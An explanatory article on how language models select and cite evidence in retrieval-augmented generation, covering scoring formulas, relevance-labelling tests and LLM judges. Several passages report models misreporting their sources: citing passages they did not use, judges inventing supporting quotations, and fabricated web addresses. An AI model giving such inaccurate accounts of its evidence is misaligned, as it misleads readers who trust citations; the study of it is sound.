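# How well language models select evidence from retrieved passages

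## What evidence selection is

Evidence selection is a language model's choice of which passages to use and cite from those it has received. It is part of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages from a document collection and the model uses them to answer a question, usually with numbered citations. Chatbots that search the web work this way, as do many tools for querying medical literature or a company's own files. The model has to choose because the search step rarely returns only useful text.

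Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and trained a text generator to answer from the five or ten passages closest to each question. Their system printed no citations, but it did give every passage an explicit weight. In one version the generator worked out how probable an answer was given each passage alone, and the system added up the results, weighting each by the probability that the search component assigned to the passage:

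p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the top k passages, where k is the number of passages the search step keeps. Later systems generally put all the passages into one prompt instead. Any weighing then happens inside the model, which doesn't output the weights. The citations are the main visible sign of it.

### From question to cited answer

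Gao, Xiong and colleagues explain in their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) that, before any question arrives, the builders of a system split the documents into passages and convert each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then answers questions in three stages: retrieval, selection and writing. Kim, Sohn and colleagues divided the process this way in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) to score each stage separately on medical questions.

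Take the question "Which river flows through the city that hosted the 2012 Summer Olympics?", which adapts an example from Dasgupta, Parikh and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *CURATOR*. In the retrieval stage the system converts the question into a vector too, compares it with the vector of every passage, and keeps the k most similar. Suppose k is five and the search returns these, most similar first:

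1. London hosted the 2012 Summer Olympics.
2. The 2024 Summer Olympics opened on the Seine, the river that flows through Paris.
3. Rio de Janeiro hosted the 2016 Summer Olympics.
4. The United States won the most gold medals at the 2012 Summer Olympics.
5. The River Thames flows through London.

Only passages 1 and 5 of the five retrieved passages help answer the question. It is a multi-hop question, meaning that its answer needs facts from two or more passages joined in a chain. Passage 1 supplies the city and passage 5 supplies the river. The search step measures similarity to the question, which is an imperfect guide to usefulness. Passage 5 comes last because it never mentions the Olympics, while passage 2 mentions a river, a city and a Summer Olympics but doesn't help. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that a piece of text can look irrelevant by itself and become relevant only beside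 another piece. Here, a reader can't tell that the Thames matters without first reading that London was the host.

In the selection stage, the model is given the question and all five passages and chooses which to use. Selection and writing are distinct jobs, but in an ordinary system the model does both in one pass. Some newer designs, including *CURATOR*, put a separate selector before the answering model. A good selection here is passages 1 and 5. In the writing stage, the model might answer that the host city was London, citing passage 1, and that the river is the Thames, citing passage 5.

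### Why selection is a stage of its own

Selection is worth measuring because a model can be given good passages and still answer badly. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the passages held enough information to construct an answer. When the information was there, the strongest models of 2024, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well but still got some questions wrong. When they failed, they gave a wrong answer more often than they declined to answer.

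In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models override relevant evidence. They broke 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 sub-questions and had three models answer each one in three ways: from the retrieved passages only, from the passages plus the model's own knowledge, and with no passages. They concluded that the search had found relevant evidence but the model had overridden it for 28.4% of sub-questions, and that the search had found nothing relevant for only 7.0%. This suggests that models fail to use evidence more often than the search fails to find it, but the 28.4% is probably a rough figure. The models were small or old (GPT-4o mini, Llama-3-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash), the rate ranged from 12.5% for Gemini to 38.2% for Llama, and relevance was based on the search tool's own similarity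 score. Some of the "overridden" passages may never have contained the answer, which would be a failure of the search.

Other work finds much less waste. *PageRecall* (2026) tests question answering over scientific papers, where the system shows the model four pages of a paper. When the right page was among the four, 45 of the model's 48 citations were correct. Most of the missing evidence was missing because the page search had failed to retrieve it. How much retrieved evidence a model wastes seems to depend heavily on the task.

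A model can select the right evidence and still use it incorrectly. In *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a test built on unusual clinical cases, models made many mistakes even when given the correct case report directly. They added treatments that the report did not recommend or left out conditions attached to its advice. These are errors in reading and writing, which a selection score would not measure.

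A model can still answer correctly from a poor retrieved set. If one passage in five is useful and the model cites that one alone, selection has made up for much of the poor retrieval. A model can also rely on what it learned in training. The 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer, and Joren and colleagues found that 2024 models were right 35–62% of the time when the passages lacked sufficient information. Memory accounts for much of the 35–62%, but some of those correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some came from passages that filled one gap in the model's knowledge without settling the question. Relying on memory is a problem in a system that is supposed to show its sources, since the answer may be right while nothing in the retrieved set supports it. Models also don't reliably refrain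 from citing passages when the evidence is absent. In *PageRecall*, the instructions allowed the model to return nothing, yet when the right page was missing it still cited something in 31 of 45 cases, and only 7 of those 31 citations were correct.

The separation also helps an engineer decide what to repair when an answer is wrong. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates answers that failed because the right text never reached the model from answers that failed even though the model received it. Retrieving more passages made the right text more likely to be present, but answer quality rose only up to a moderate number of passages and then fell. An engineer who tracked only the retrieval score would have kept adding passages and made the answers worse.

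### Four outcomes and two fractions

To score selection, an evaluator first determines whether each retrieved passage is relevant and whether the model cited it. Studies define relevance differently, so the evaluator needs to state which test they use. For the Olympics question, we count a passage as relevant if it states a fact that the answer needs.

Now suppose the model writes a worse answer than before. It says that the 2012 host was London, citing passages 3 and 4, and that the river is the Thames, citing passage 5. The five passages then cover all four possible outcomes:

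| | Cited | Not cited |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant** | Passage 5 (Thames) | Passage 1 (London as host) |
| **Irrelevant** | Passages 3 and 4 (Rio, gold medals) | Passage 2 (the Seine) |

Selection precision is the share of the retrieved passages the model cites that are relevant:

selection precision = relevant and cited ÷ (relevant and cited + irrelevant and cited)

The model cited three passages and one was relevant, so precision is 1/3. Selection recall is the share of the relevant passages in the retrieved set that the model cites:

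selection recall = relevant and cited ÷ (relevant and cited + relevant and not cited)

The model cited one of the two relevant passages, so its recall is 1/2. Its answer, the Thames, is correct, so a test of the answer alone would have given it full marks.

A model can easily raise either fraction alone. Citing all five passages gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/5, while citing only passage 5 gives a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/2. Irrelevant passages that the model doesn't cite, like the one about the Seine, appear in neither fraction, so the model gets no direct credit for not citing them. Recall also counts only the relevant passages that were retrieved. If the search had missed the Thames passage, that would count against retrieval, and the model could still reach a recall of 1 by citing passage 1.

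In a fifth case, which the table doesn't cover, the model may cite a source the search never returned, such as a history of London's bridges. This is called a self-generated reference. Kim and colleagues left these references out of both fractions because only retrieved passages get relevance labels. A model could therefore score perfectly on selection even if half its references were self-generated, so the number of self-generated references should be reported with the two scores.

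Some self-generated references are real works that the model reproduces from its training data, while others do not exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for invented web addresses in the answers of ten commercial systems, most of them search-connected models from 2024 and 2025. They tested whether each cited address worked and, if not, whether the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, had ever stored a copy. Between 3% and 13% of addresses, depending on the system, failed both tests and probably never existed. The method can mislabel a real page as invented if the archive missed it. It also cannot detect a working address that the system never retrieved, so it measures only invention, which is one part of the fifth case.

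### What each error costs the reader

An irrelevant citation doesn't help the reader check a claim. Someone who follows the citation for London as host and lands on a page about Rio learns nothing about whether the claim is true, and has some reason to doubt the rest. Most readers will not open the citation at all. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate their trust in answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations that matched the answer, and others saw links picked at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though less than matching ones did. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%.

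People who know they are in an experiment may well check sources more than usual. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an analysis of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025, found that users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. At that rate, a bad citation mostly has the same effect as a good one, which is to make the answer look checked.

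When a model leaves out a relevant passage, the reader misses a fact that the system had already found. This matters little in the Olympics example, where the model still gives the answer, but it matters more when a full answer has several parts. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses the question of when the United States broke away from England, which has more than one defensible answer. The United States declared independence in July 1776, and the Treaty of Paris was signed in September 1783. A model that omits the passage on the treaty gives only the first date and cites it properly. Even a reader who opens every link will find nothing wrong, because nothing on the page points to the omitted passage. Omission is therefore arguably the worse of the two errors, at least for readers who check the citations.

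### Early measurements of citations

Gao and colleagues note that research teams in 2021 and 2022 used human judges to evaluate experimental systems that cite their sources. In 2023, soon after search-connected chatbots reached the public, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people audit the answers of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. A month later Gao and colleagues released ALCE, the first benchmark to score citations automatically, which uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. On one of its three sets of questions, about half of the output of ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support from the passages cited.

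Both projects call their scores "citation precision" and "citation recall", which are easy to confuse with the fractions above. Their scores measure citation support, meaning whether a cited passage backs the sentence it is attached to. Their recall is a share of sentences, whereas selection recall is a share of relevant passages. If the model had answered the Olympics question by writing that the United States won the most gold medals in 2012, citing passage 4, the citation support would be perfect, but selection precision and recall would both be zero.

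Models also cite sources that are on topic but do not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For the leading commercial models, more than 80% of citations led to a page on the same topic as the claim, but only 39–77% led to one that supported the facts stated.

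A judge can score support using only the answer and the pages it cites. Measuring selection recall also requires someone to label the passages that the model did not cite.

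## Labelling which passages are relevant

Researchers use at least five tests to decide whether a retrieved passage is relevant, and the choice of test can greatly change the selection scores.

### Five tests of relevance

The loosest test of relevance is whether a passage is on the same topic as the question. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes being on topic from being useful. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) used TREC's four grades. Grade 0 means that the passage has nothing to do with the question, and grade 1 that it seems related but contains no part of an answer. Grade 2 passages contain at least a partial answer, perhaps buried in other material, and grade 3 passages are devoted to the question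 and contain an answer. NIST's assessors gave an average of 84 passages per question a grade of 2 or 3 and another 73 a grade of 1, so counting grade 1 as relevant almost doubles the number of relevant passages.

A second test is whether the passage contains the answer string, such as "Thames". A program can check this with almost no computation, but the string may appear for an unrelated reason, and some answers appear in no passage. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) gives the example of a company whose revenue was $8 million in 2023, according to one passage, and $10 million in 2024, according to another. A reader needs both passages to work out that revenue grew by 25%, but neither contains "25%".

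The third test uses a natural language inference model, as ALCE does to score citations. A passage counts as relevant if the model classifies it as entailing the answer. This removes most accidental word matches. However, testing passages one at a time will reject a passage that supplies only part of the evidence the answer needs. The model can also test several passages together, but then someone still has to work out which ones the answer needed.

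The must-have test starts from a list of facts that a correct answer has to contain. It comes from a 2003 TREC evaluation, where assessors separated "vital" facts from ones that were merely good to have. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, revived the method with GPT-4o writing the lists. For a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, one must-have statement was that they captured and sold slaves to European traders. In their medical study, Kim and colleagues label a passage relevant if it fully or partly supports at least one must-have statement. The labels depend on who wrote the list. In one automatic list for the slave-trade question, the statement that rulers waged wars to capture slaves was vital, while in a list edited by people, the sale of war captives was optional. A passage about war captives could therefore be relevant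 under only the first list.

The last test relies on how a dataset was built. Its makers choose some passages, write a question that needs them, and record those passages as the evidence. Every other passage counts as irrelevant, even if nobody has read it.

To compare the five, take the Olympics question again ("Which river flows through the city that hosted the 2012 Summer Olympics?") and add two passages to the original five:

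6. The River Thames rises in Gloucestershire.
7. The River Thames runs through London, host of the 2012 Summer Olympics.

Suppose the topic is the Summer Olympics and the answer string is "Thames". The must-have statements are that London was the host and that the Thames flows through London. The question's author wrote it from passages 1 and 5. The last two rows of the table give the scores of a model that cites those two passages.

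| Passage | Same topic | Answer string | Entails the answer | Must-have statement | Known evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. London hosted in 2012 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The Seine and Paris, 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 3. Rio hosted in 2016 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Gold medals in 2012 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 5. The Thames flows through London | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
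| 6. The Thames rises in Gloucestershire | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 7. The Thames runs through the 2012 host | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Selection precision** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Selection recall** | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

The model makes the same sensible choice in every column, but its scores range from zero to perfect. The must-have test is probably the best of the five for measuring selection, because it accepts each passage in a chain of evidence and rejects passages that merely share a topic or a word. It also takes more work, because someone has to write the list and compare every passage with it.

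Evaluators also have to choose how much text each label covers. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) labels the relevant sentences inside each passage. A ten-sentence passage with one useful sentence therefore counts as one-tenth relevant, whereas a passage-level label would rate it the same as a passage that is useful throughout.

### Hard cases and the bias they introduce

Changing a passage's label from irrelevant to relevant raises precision if the model cited the passage, and also raises recall unless it was already perfect. If the model didn't cite the passage, precision stays the same and recall falls, unless it was already zero. Lenient labelling can therefore raise precision but not lower it, while its effect on recall depends on which passages the model cited.

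The most common hard case is a passage that gives only partial support, such as the right drug but not the dose. Counting such passages as relevant, as Kim and colleagues do, tends to raise precision, but it lowers recall for a model that skips a partial passage in favour of a fuller one.

A relevance test that ignores dates can mislabel outdated passages. For example, if the question is how many countries are in the European Union, a topic test labels a 2014 passage that gives the number as 28 relevant. A model that cites this passage gets undeserved credit for precision, and a model that rightly ignores it loses recall. An outdated answer key is worse. If the key still has 28, a string test labels the 2014 passage relevant and a newer one that gives 27 irrelevant, so a model that cites only the newer passage scores zero on both precision and recall.

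Some passages repeat one another, often because of how the documents were split. TREC's collection uses windows of ten sentences that advance five sentences at a time, so neighbouring passages share half their text. If two such passages contain the same fact and the model cites only one, its recall drops even though it has missed no information. The model in the table scores only 2/3 under the must-have test because passage 7 repeats what passages 1 and 5 establish. A model that cites every copy gets several correct citations for one fact, which inflates its precision. An evaluator can reduce both effects by grouping passages that support the same statement and counting each group once.

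Useful passages that nobody labelled are harder to detect. The TREC collection holds 113.5 million passages, too many to read. For each question in 2024, assessors working fully by hand read only the passages that at least one participating system had ranked in its top 20, about 330 on average. Passages outside that pool have no label, and when a later system retrieves one, evaluators commonly treat it as irrelevant. Passage 7 has this problem in the known-evidence column. A model that cites it loses precision and may lose recall, because a correct citation goes uncounted, while a model that overlooks it gets too high a recall score because the omission isn't penalized.

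Using an LLM to save labour can add to these gaps. In one arm of the 2024 exercise, GPT-4o removed passages it judged to have nothing to do with the question before the assessors saw the rest. This cut the assessors' reading by about 40%, but they never saw any useful passages that GPT-4o wrongly removed.

### Experts, assessors and LLM judges

Domain experts are the natural choice for specialised questions, but they are expensive. The experts recruited by Kim and colleagues compared passages with must-have statements 30,800 times for 200 medical questions with 16 passages each. For general questions, evaluators more often hire trained assessors. *UMBRELA* (2024), which introduces an open-source tool for labelling relevance with an LLM, gives the examples of retired intelligence analysts at TREC and editors at search companies, and calls their work slow and costly. The cost limits how much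 they can label. In 2024 NIST's assessors labelled 27 questions entirely by hand, while the UMBRELA tool, running GPT-4o, labelled all 301.

In *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), Bing's engineers reported that LLM labels were more accurate than those of crowd workers or Bing's own staff, as well as faster and many times cheaper. However, they used a private version of GPT-4, and they measured how accurately the labels predicted web searchers' preferences rather than whether a passage supported a particular fact.

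Studies of labelling usually report chance-corrected agreement, which measures how far two labellers agree beyond what they would reach by labelling at random in the same proportions. The usual version is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because often most of the retrieved passages are irrelevant. Two people who each call a random 10% of passages relevant will agree on 82% of all the passages (0.9² + 0.1²), but their kappa will be zero. The medical experts' agreement on relevance was 0.757 by a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which is good for this kind of task.

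LLM judges do less well on individual passages, and they tend to be lenient. In the 2024 TREC labels, GPT-4o gave a grade of 2 or above to about 110 passages per question, while the assessors gave it to 84. Upadhyay and colleagues found that GPT-4o often drew inferences that a person would not. For example, it gave the top grade to a passage that described the Roman general Marius through clues without naming him, and the assessor gave that passage the lowest grade. The assessors made mistakes too. For a question about cancer rates on "the east coast", one gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage, which GPT-4o rejected. No two assessors labelled the same question, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement would also occur between people.

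The following year's results, reported in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), were no better. Assessors graded passages from 0 to 4 according to how many parts of a long question each one answered. The best LLM judge, GPT-OSS 120B, gave the same grade as the assessors 34% of the time (kappa 0.21), and GPT-5 did so 29% of the time (kappa 0.10). These figures count a near miss on the five-grade scale as a full disagreement, so a yes-or-no test would probably give higher ones.

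Even yes-or-no labels from small models are unreliable. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on older TREC collections. With yes-or-no labels, the models rated 19–45% of passages too highly and only 2–11% too low, and kappa ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. Shortening a passage without changing its meaning tended to lower its grade, and words shared with the question also affected the models' grades. The eventual goal in *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) is to let an LLM label the passages it is confident about and send the rest to people. This would not have worked with Yu and colleagues' models, which on average gave their yes-or-no labels more than 95% probability even when the labels were wrong.

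Many researchers still endorse LLM judges because the judges rank whole systems much as people do. In the 2024 exercise, the ranking from GPT-4o's labels had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking from the assessors' labels on one standard measure (1 would mean the same order). When Upadhyay and colleagues compared the rankings one question at a time, the average correlation fell to 0.55. A judge that is equally lenient towards every system can still put them in the right order, but someone who wants to know whether a model's selection precision is 40% or 60% needs accurate labels. LLM labels don't always preserve rankings either. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier work on Brazilian Portuguese collections in which they preserved the ranking of search systems on several measures, but not on precision and recall over the top ten results.

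### The TREC 2024 comparison on citation support

LLM judges also score how well cited passages support an answer. The largest comparison with human judges on this task is *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025). NIST's assessors and GPT-4o both judged answers from 45 submitted systems to 36 questions, labelling each sentence as having full, partial or no support from the first passage it cited. The assessors made 6,742 judgments on 22 of the questions without seeing GPT-4o's labels. They made another 4,165 on the other 14 questions, where they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it.

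When the assessors worked from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. Given how often each side used each label, random labelling would have matched about 34% of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.33. GPT-4o was again more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the assessors.

When the assessors could see GPT-4o's label, agreement rose to 72%. The two groups of questions were different, which may explain some of the rise, but the label probably influenced the assessors too. The organisers of another TREC evaluation kept LLMs out of their human labelling because they were concerned about this kind of bias, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026).

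To check who was right when GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed, Thakur and colleagues had another person re-judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. Among those from the 22 questions, this person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the original assessor 31% (kappas of 0.29 and −0.03). The assessors had sometimes missed text in the middle or at the end of a passage, or seemed to rely on what they already knew. For example, one answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave both ages, but the assessor marked it as no support. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, confused similar terms such as "police" and "security specialists", or marked a passage as partial support when it shared only a theme with the sentence.

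This is decent evidence that the assessors' labels contain many errors, but weaker evidence that GPT-4o's are good. The re-check relied on one person, who still disagreed with GPT-4o about half the time. A second LLM, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o more than either person did (kappa 0.60 on the from-scratch cases), but two LLMs can share a bias. In these disputed cases, both LLMs chose partial support about half the time.

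A newer judge was also lenient in 2025. Upadhyay and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 120B ranked systems on citation support much as the human assessors did but gave most of them higher scores. One system scored 0.68 with the LLM as judge and 0.41 with the assessors.

### When the wrong page looks right

Human labels are unreliable, so it helps to test model judges on errors whose location is known. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, did this with American court opinions and legal briefs. Verma took real citations and either replaced the case with an unrelated one or changed only the number of the page cited within the case, then asked 14 model configurations whether the cited text supported the claim.

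The models caught 93–100% of the citations to an unrelated case. Wrong pages were much harder to catch, because a different page of the same case usually discusses the same dispute and the same law. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 77% in briefs, and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught only slightly more, at 59.8% and 82%. GPT-5 also rejected 11.6% of the valid citations in opinions and 14.4% in briefs.

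Verma found three patterns in the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 accepted:

- **Invented support.** In about two-thirds of the misses, GPT-5 justified its decision by claiming that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there.
- **Matching by topic.** GPT-5 treated a shared dispute or legal doctrine as enough, without checking the specific claim. Verma gives no rate for this pattern.
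- **Unchecked quotations.** Many of the claims quoted the cited case word for word. Among the misses of this kind, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the page 92% of the time.

The patterns overlap. In one case the claim quoted a rule that courts must analyse statements in context, and the altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting quotation that the page did not contain.

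Verma then told the models to check quotations and to look for support on the cited page. This made GPT-5 more likely to reject any citation, valid or not. It caught 68.8% of the wrong pages in opinions but also rejected 16.9% of the valid citations.

The altered citations are artificial, and some of the new pages may have supported the claim by chance. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. But chance support can't explain most of the misses where the quoted words weren't on the page. A model judge that in effect tested only for topic, even when its instructions described a stricter test, would label retrieved passages poorly because they are nearly always on topic.

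### A labelling procedure

1. **Write the test down before labelling.** State what makes a passage relevant, and settle in advance how to treat partial support, outdated passages, repeats and passages without labels. For the must-have test, finish the list of statements first, so that the retrieved passages don't influence it.

2. **Have two people label the same sample independently.** Neither should see the other's labels or an LLM's. The sample can be a small part of the whole: Kim and colleagues double-labelled 1,280 of their 30,800 pairs, about 4%.

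3. **Report the agreement.** Give the raw percentage, a chance-corrected figure and the share of passages labelled relevant, since any one of these can mislead. When Verma's three analysts labelled ten citations from briefs, all three agreed on 80% of them, yet kappa was −0.07. Kappa becomes unstable when nearly all the labels are the same. Another chance-corrected measure, Gwet's AC1, gave 0.85 for the same labels.

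4. **Check the LLM judge against people, passage by passage.** Count the irrelevant passages it accepts separately from the relevant ones it rejects, because the two errors bias the scores differently. Repeat the check for each new subject: Friel and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on 94% of labels for which text an answer had used but only 78% for which text was relevant, and they tested this on just 40 questions about a Jeep manual.

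Agreement with a stronger LLM does not adequately replace this check. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) contains 144 tests in which small changes to an answer or its sources created a known error or correct case. Some open models whose scores closely tracked GPT-4's still missed certain kinds of error. An evaluator can make similar tests with little effort by replacing a relevant passage with another from the same document, as Verma did with pages.

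## Recording which passages the model used

To compute selection precision and recall, evaluators need a record of which passages the model used and labels for which are relevant. They usually use the model's citations as that record. But citations are the model's own report, and a model can cite a passage that had no effect on its answer.

### Correct and faithful citations

A model that learned in training that the Thames flows through London can answer the Olympics question from memory. If the retrieved set includes passage 5 ("The River Thames flows through London"), the model can then cite that passage. The passage supports the claim, but the answer would have been the same without it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

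A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. If passage 5 supports a statement the model wrote from memory, citing it is correct but not faithful. A reader can check correctness by opening the passage, but can't judge faithfulness from the answer, because the model can write the same sentence with the same citation whether it used the passage or remembered the fact.

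A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to confirm the river. Whether the model used the passage it cites matters more when the passages conflict with what the model learned in training, for instance because they are newer than the training data. It also matters for selection scores, since a post-rationalised citation of a relevant passage raises precision and recall even though the model did not rely on it.

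Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, for post-rationalisation. After the model had answered a question, they added a short phrase from the answer to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" is not evidence, so the model should not cite a passage for containing it. But when the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if they had chosen that passage at random, and 57% of the time if the model had earlier judged the passage relevant but not cited it.

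Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the retrieved set. The citation moved to the altered passage in 9–15% of cases on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages and in 2.9% of cases on a set with web passages, but it never moved in the control.

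Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model instructed to answer only from the passages could instead be following that instruction when it cites the altered passage, since that passage does contain the planted words. The test shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. It is weaker evidence that the answer came from the model's memory, because the passages never contradict that memory.

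Evaluators have several ways to record use, and they differ widely in cost:

| Method | What it records | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Inline markers | Passages the model cites within the answer | None |
| Reference list | Sources the model names at the end | Matching each entry to a passage |
| Selection before the answer | Passages the model picks in advance | One more output from the model |
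| Claim matching | Passages that agree with the answer's claims | Checking each claim against each passage |
| Removing a passage | Passages whose absence changes the answer | One more run per passage |
| Changing a fact | Whether a claim follows the passages or memory | One more run per fact |
| Attention scores | How much weight the model gives each passage | Little computation, but access to the model's internals |

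### What the model reports

Inline markers, such as "[5]" after a sentence, are the most convenient record because they link each claim to a numbered passage. They are sometimes unfaithful, and they can also be missing for reasons unrelated to selection. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found in *Cited but Unused* that a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters put a marker on only 12% of the claims it had taken from the passages, while the 7-billion version put one on 96%. Judged by its markers, the small model would have very low selection recall, mainly because it follows the citation format poorly. Khan and Bhuyan had to discard 9–30% of their base model's answers, depending on the question set, because at least one sentence in each answer broke the rule of one citation per sentence.

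The instructions can also limit the score. If a prompt allows at most two citations and the retrieved set contains three relevant passages, the model's recall cannot exceed 2/3.

Some models instead list their sources at the end, by title or author. The evaluator must then match each entry to a retrieved passage, as Kim and colleagues did in their medical study. Loose matching can create false matches. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) treats two titles as the same if at least 34% of their distinct words appear in both. By that rule, "2012 Summer Olympics" matches "2016 Summer Olympics", since the titles share two of four distinct words. The paper's score was the same with exact matching, so the rule apparently did no harm on its questions, but it could on a collection with many similar titles.

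Even an exact title may not identify the passage. For 186 of the 499 questions in one of Khan and Bhuyan's sets, all five retrieved passages came from a single document, so a reference to that document could mean any of the five. A list of sources at the end of an answer also doesn't show which claim each source is meant to support.

A third option is to ask the model to select passages before it answers. Cohere's standard prompt for Command R+ does this in four steps: the model predicts which passages are relevant, predicts which it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes it again with them. The advantage is that the model chooses explicitly before it has written an answer to justify. However, it may already have the answer in memory, and all the passages stay in the prompt, so the answer need not follow the selection. Wallat and colleagues used this procedure, and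 the citations still moved to the planted phrases.

An evaluator could also ask the model which passage mattered most. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-70B on 200 questions. The model had to name the document whose removal would change its decision the most, and the researchers checked its answer by removing each document in turn. The model named the right one for only 26% of questions. This task is harder than listing the passages it used, because several documents may matter almost equally, but the result still gives little reason to trust self-reports.

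### Matching claims to passages

An evaluator can ignore the citations and compare the content of the answer with that of the passages. *RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this with an LLM, which splits both the answer and a prepared reference answer into separate claims, then checks which claims appear in which texts. A passage counts as relevant if it contains at least one claim from the reference answer, which is close to the must-have test.

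Context utilisation measures how much of the useful information in the passages reaches the answer:

context utilisation = reference claims in both the passages and the answer ÷ reference claims in the passages

Noise sensitivity measures how much unwanted material the answer picks up from the passages. RAGChecker calculates it separately for relevant and irrelevant passages:

relevant noise sensitivity = answer claims that are in a relevant passage but not in the reference answer ÷ all answer claims

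irrelevant noise sensitivity = answer claims that are in an irrelevant passage but not in the reference answer ÷ all answer claims

Suppose the reference answer to the Olympics question makes two claims: London hosted the 2012 Games, and the Thames flows through London. The search returns the original five passages, but passage 5 now adds that London held its last frost fair on the river in 1814. The model's answer makes four claims:

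| Claim in the answer | In the reference answer? | Where it appears | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Thames flows through London | Yes | Passage 5 (relevant) | Correct |
| London held its last frost fair on it in 1814 | No | Passage 5 (relevant) | Relevant noise |
| The United States won the most gold medals in 2012 | No | Passage 4 (irrelevant) | Irrelevant noise |
| The Thames is 215 miles long | No | No passage | "Hallucination" |

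Passages 1 and 5 contain both reference claims, but the answer includes only the one about the Thames, so context utilisation is 1/2. Relevant and irrelevant noise sensitivity are each 1/4.

All four claims are true. RAGChecker treats every claim that is missing from the reference answer as incorrect, so a brief reference answer makes a fuller answer look noisy. Claim matching also can't show whether the model used a passage, because the model gets credit for the Thames whether the fact came from passage 5 or from its training. Claim matching has two advantages over citations. It works on answers that have no citations, and it doesn't penalise a model for ignoring a second passage that repeats the first, because context utilisation counts facts.

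The checking adds up. GPT-4's answers contained about 12 claims on average, and comparing 12 claims with 20 passages takes 240 checks.

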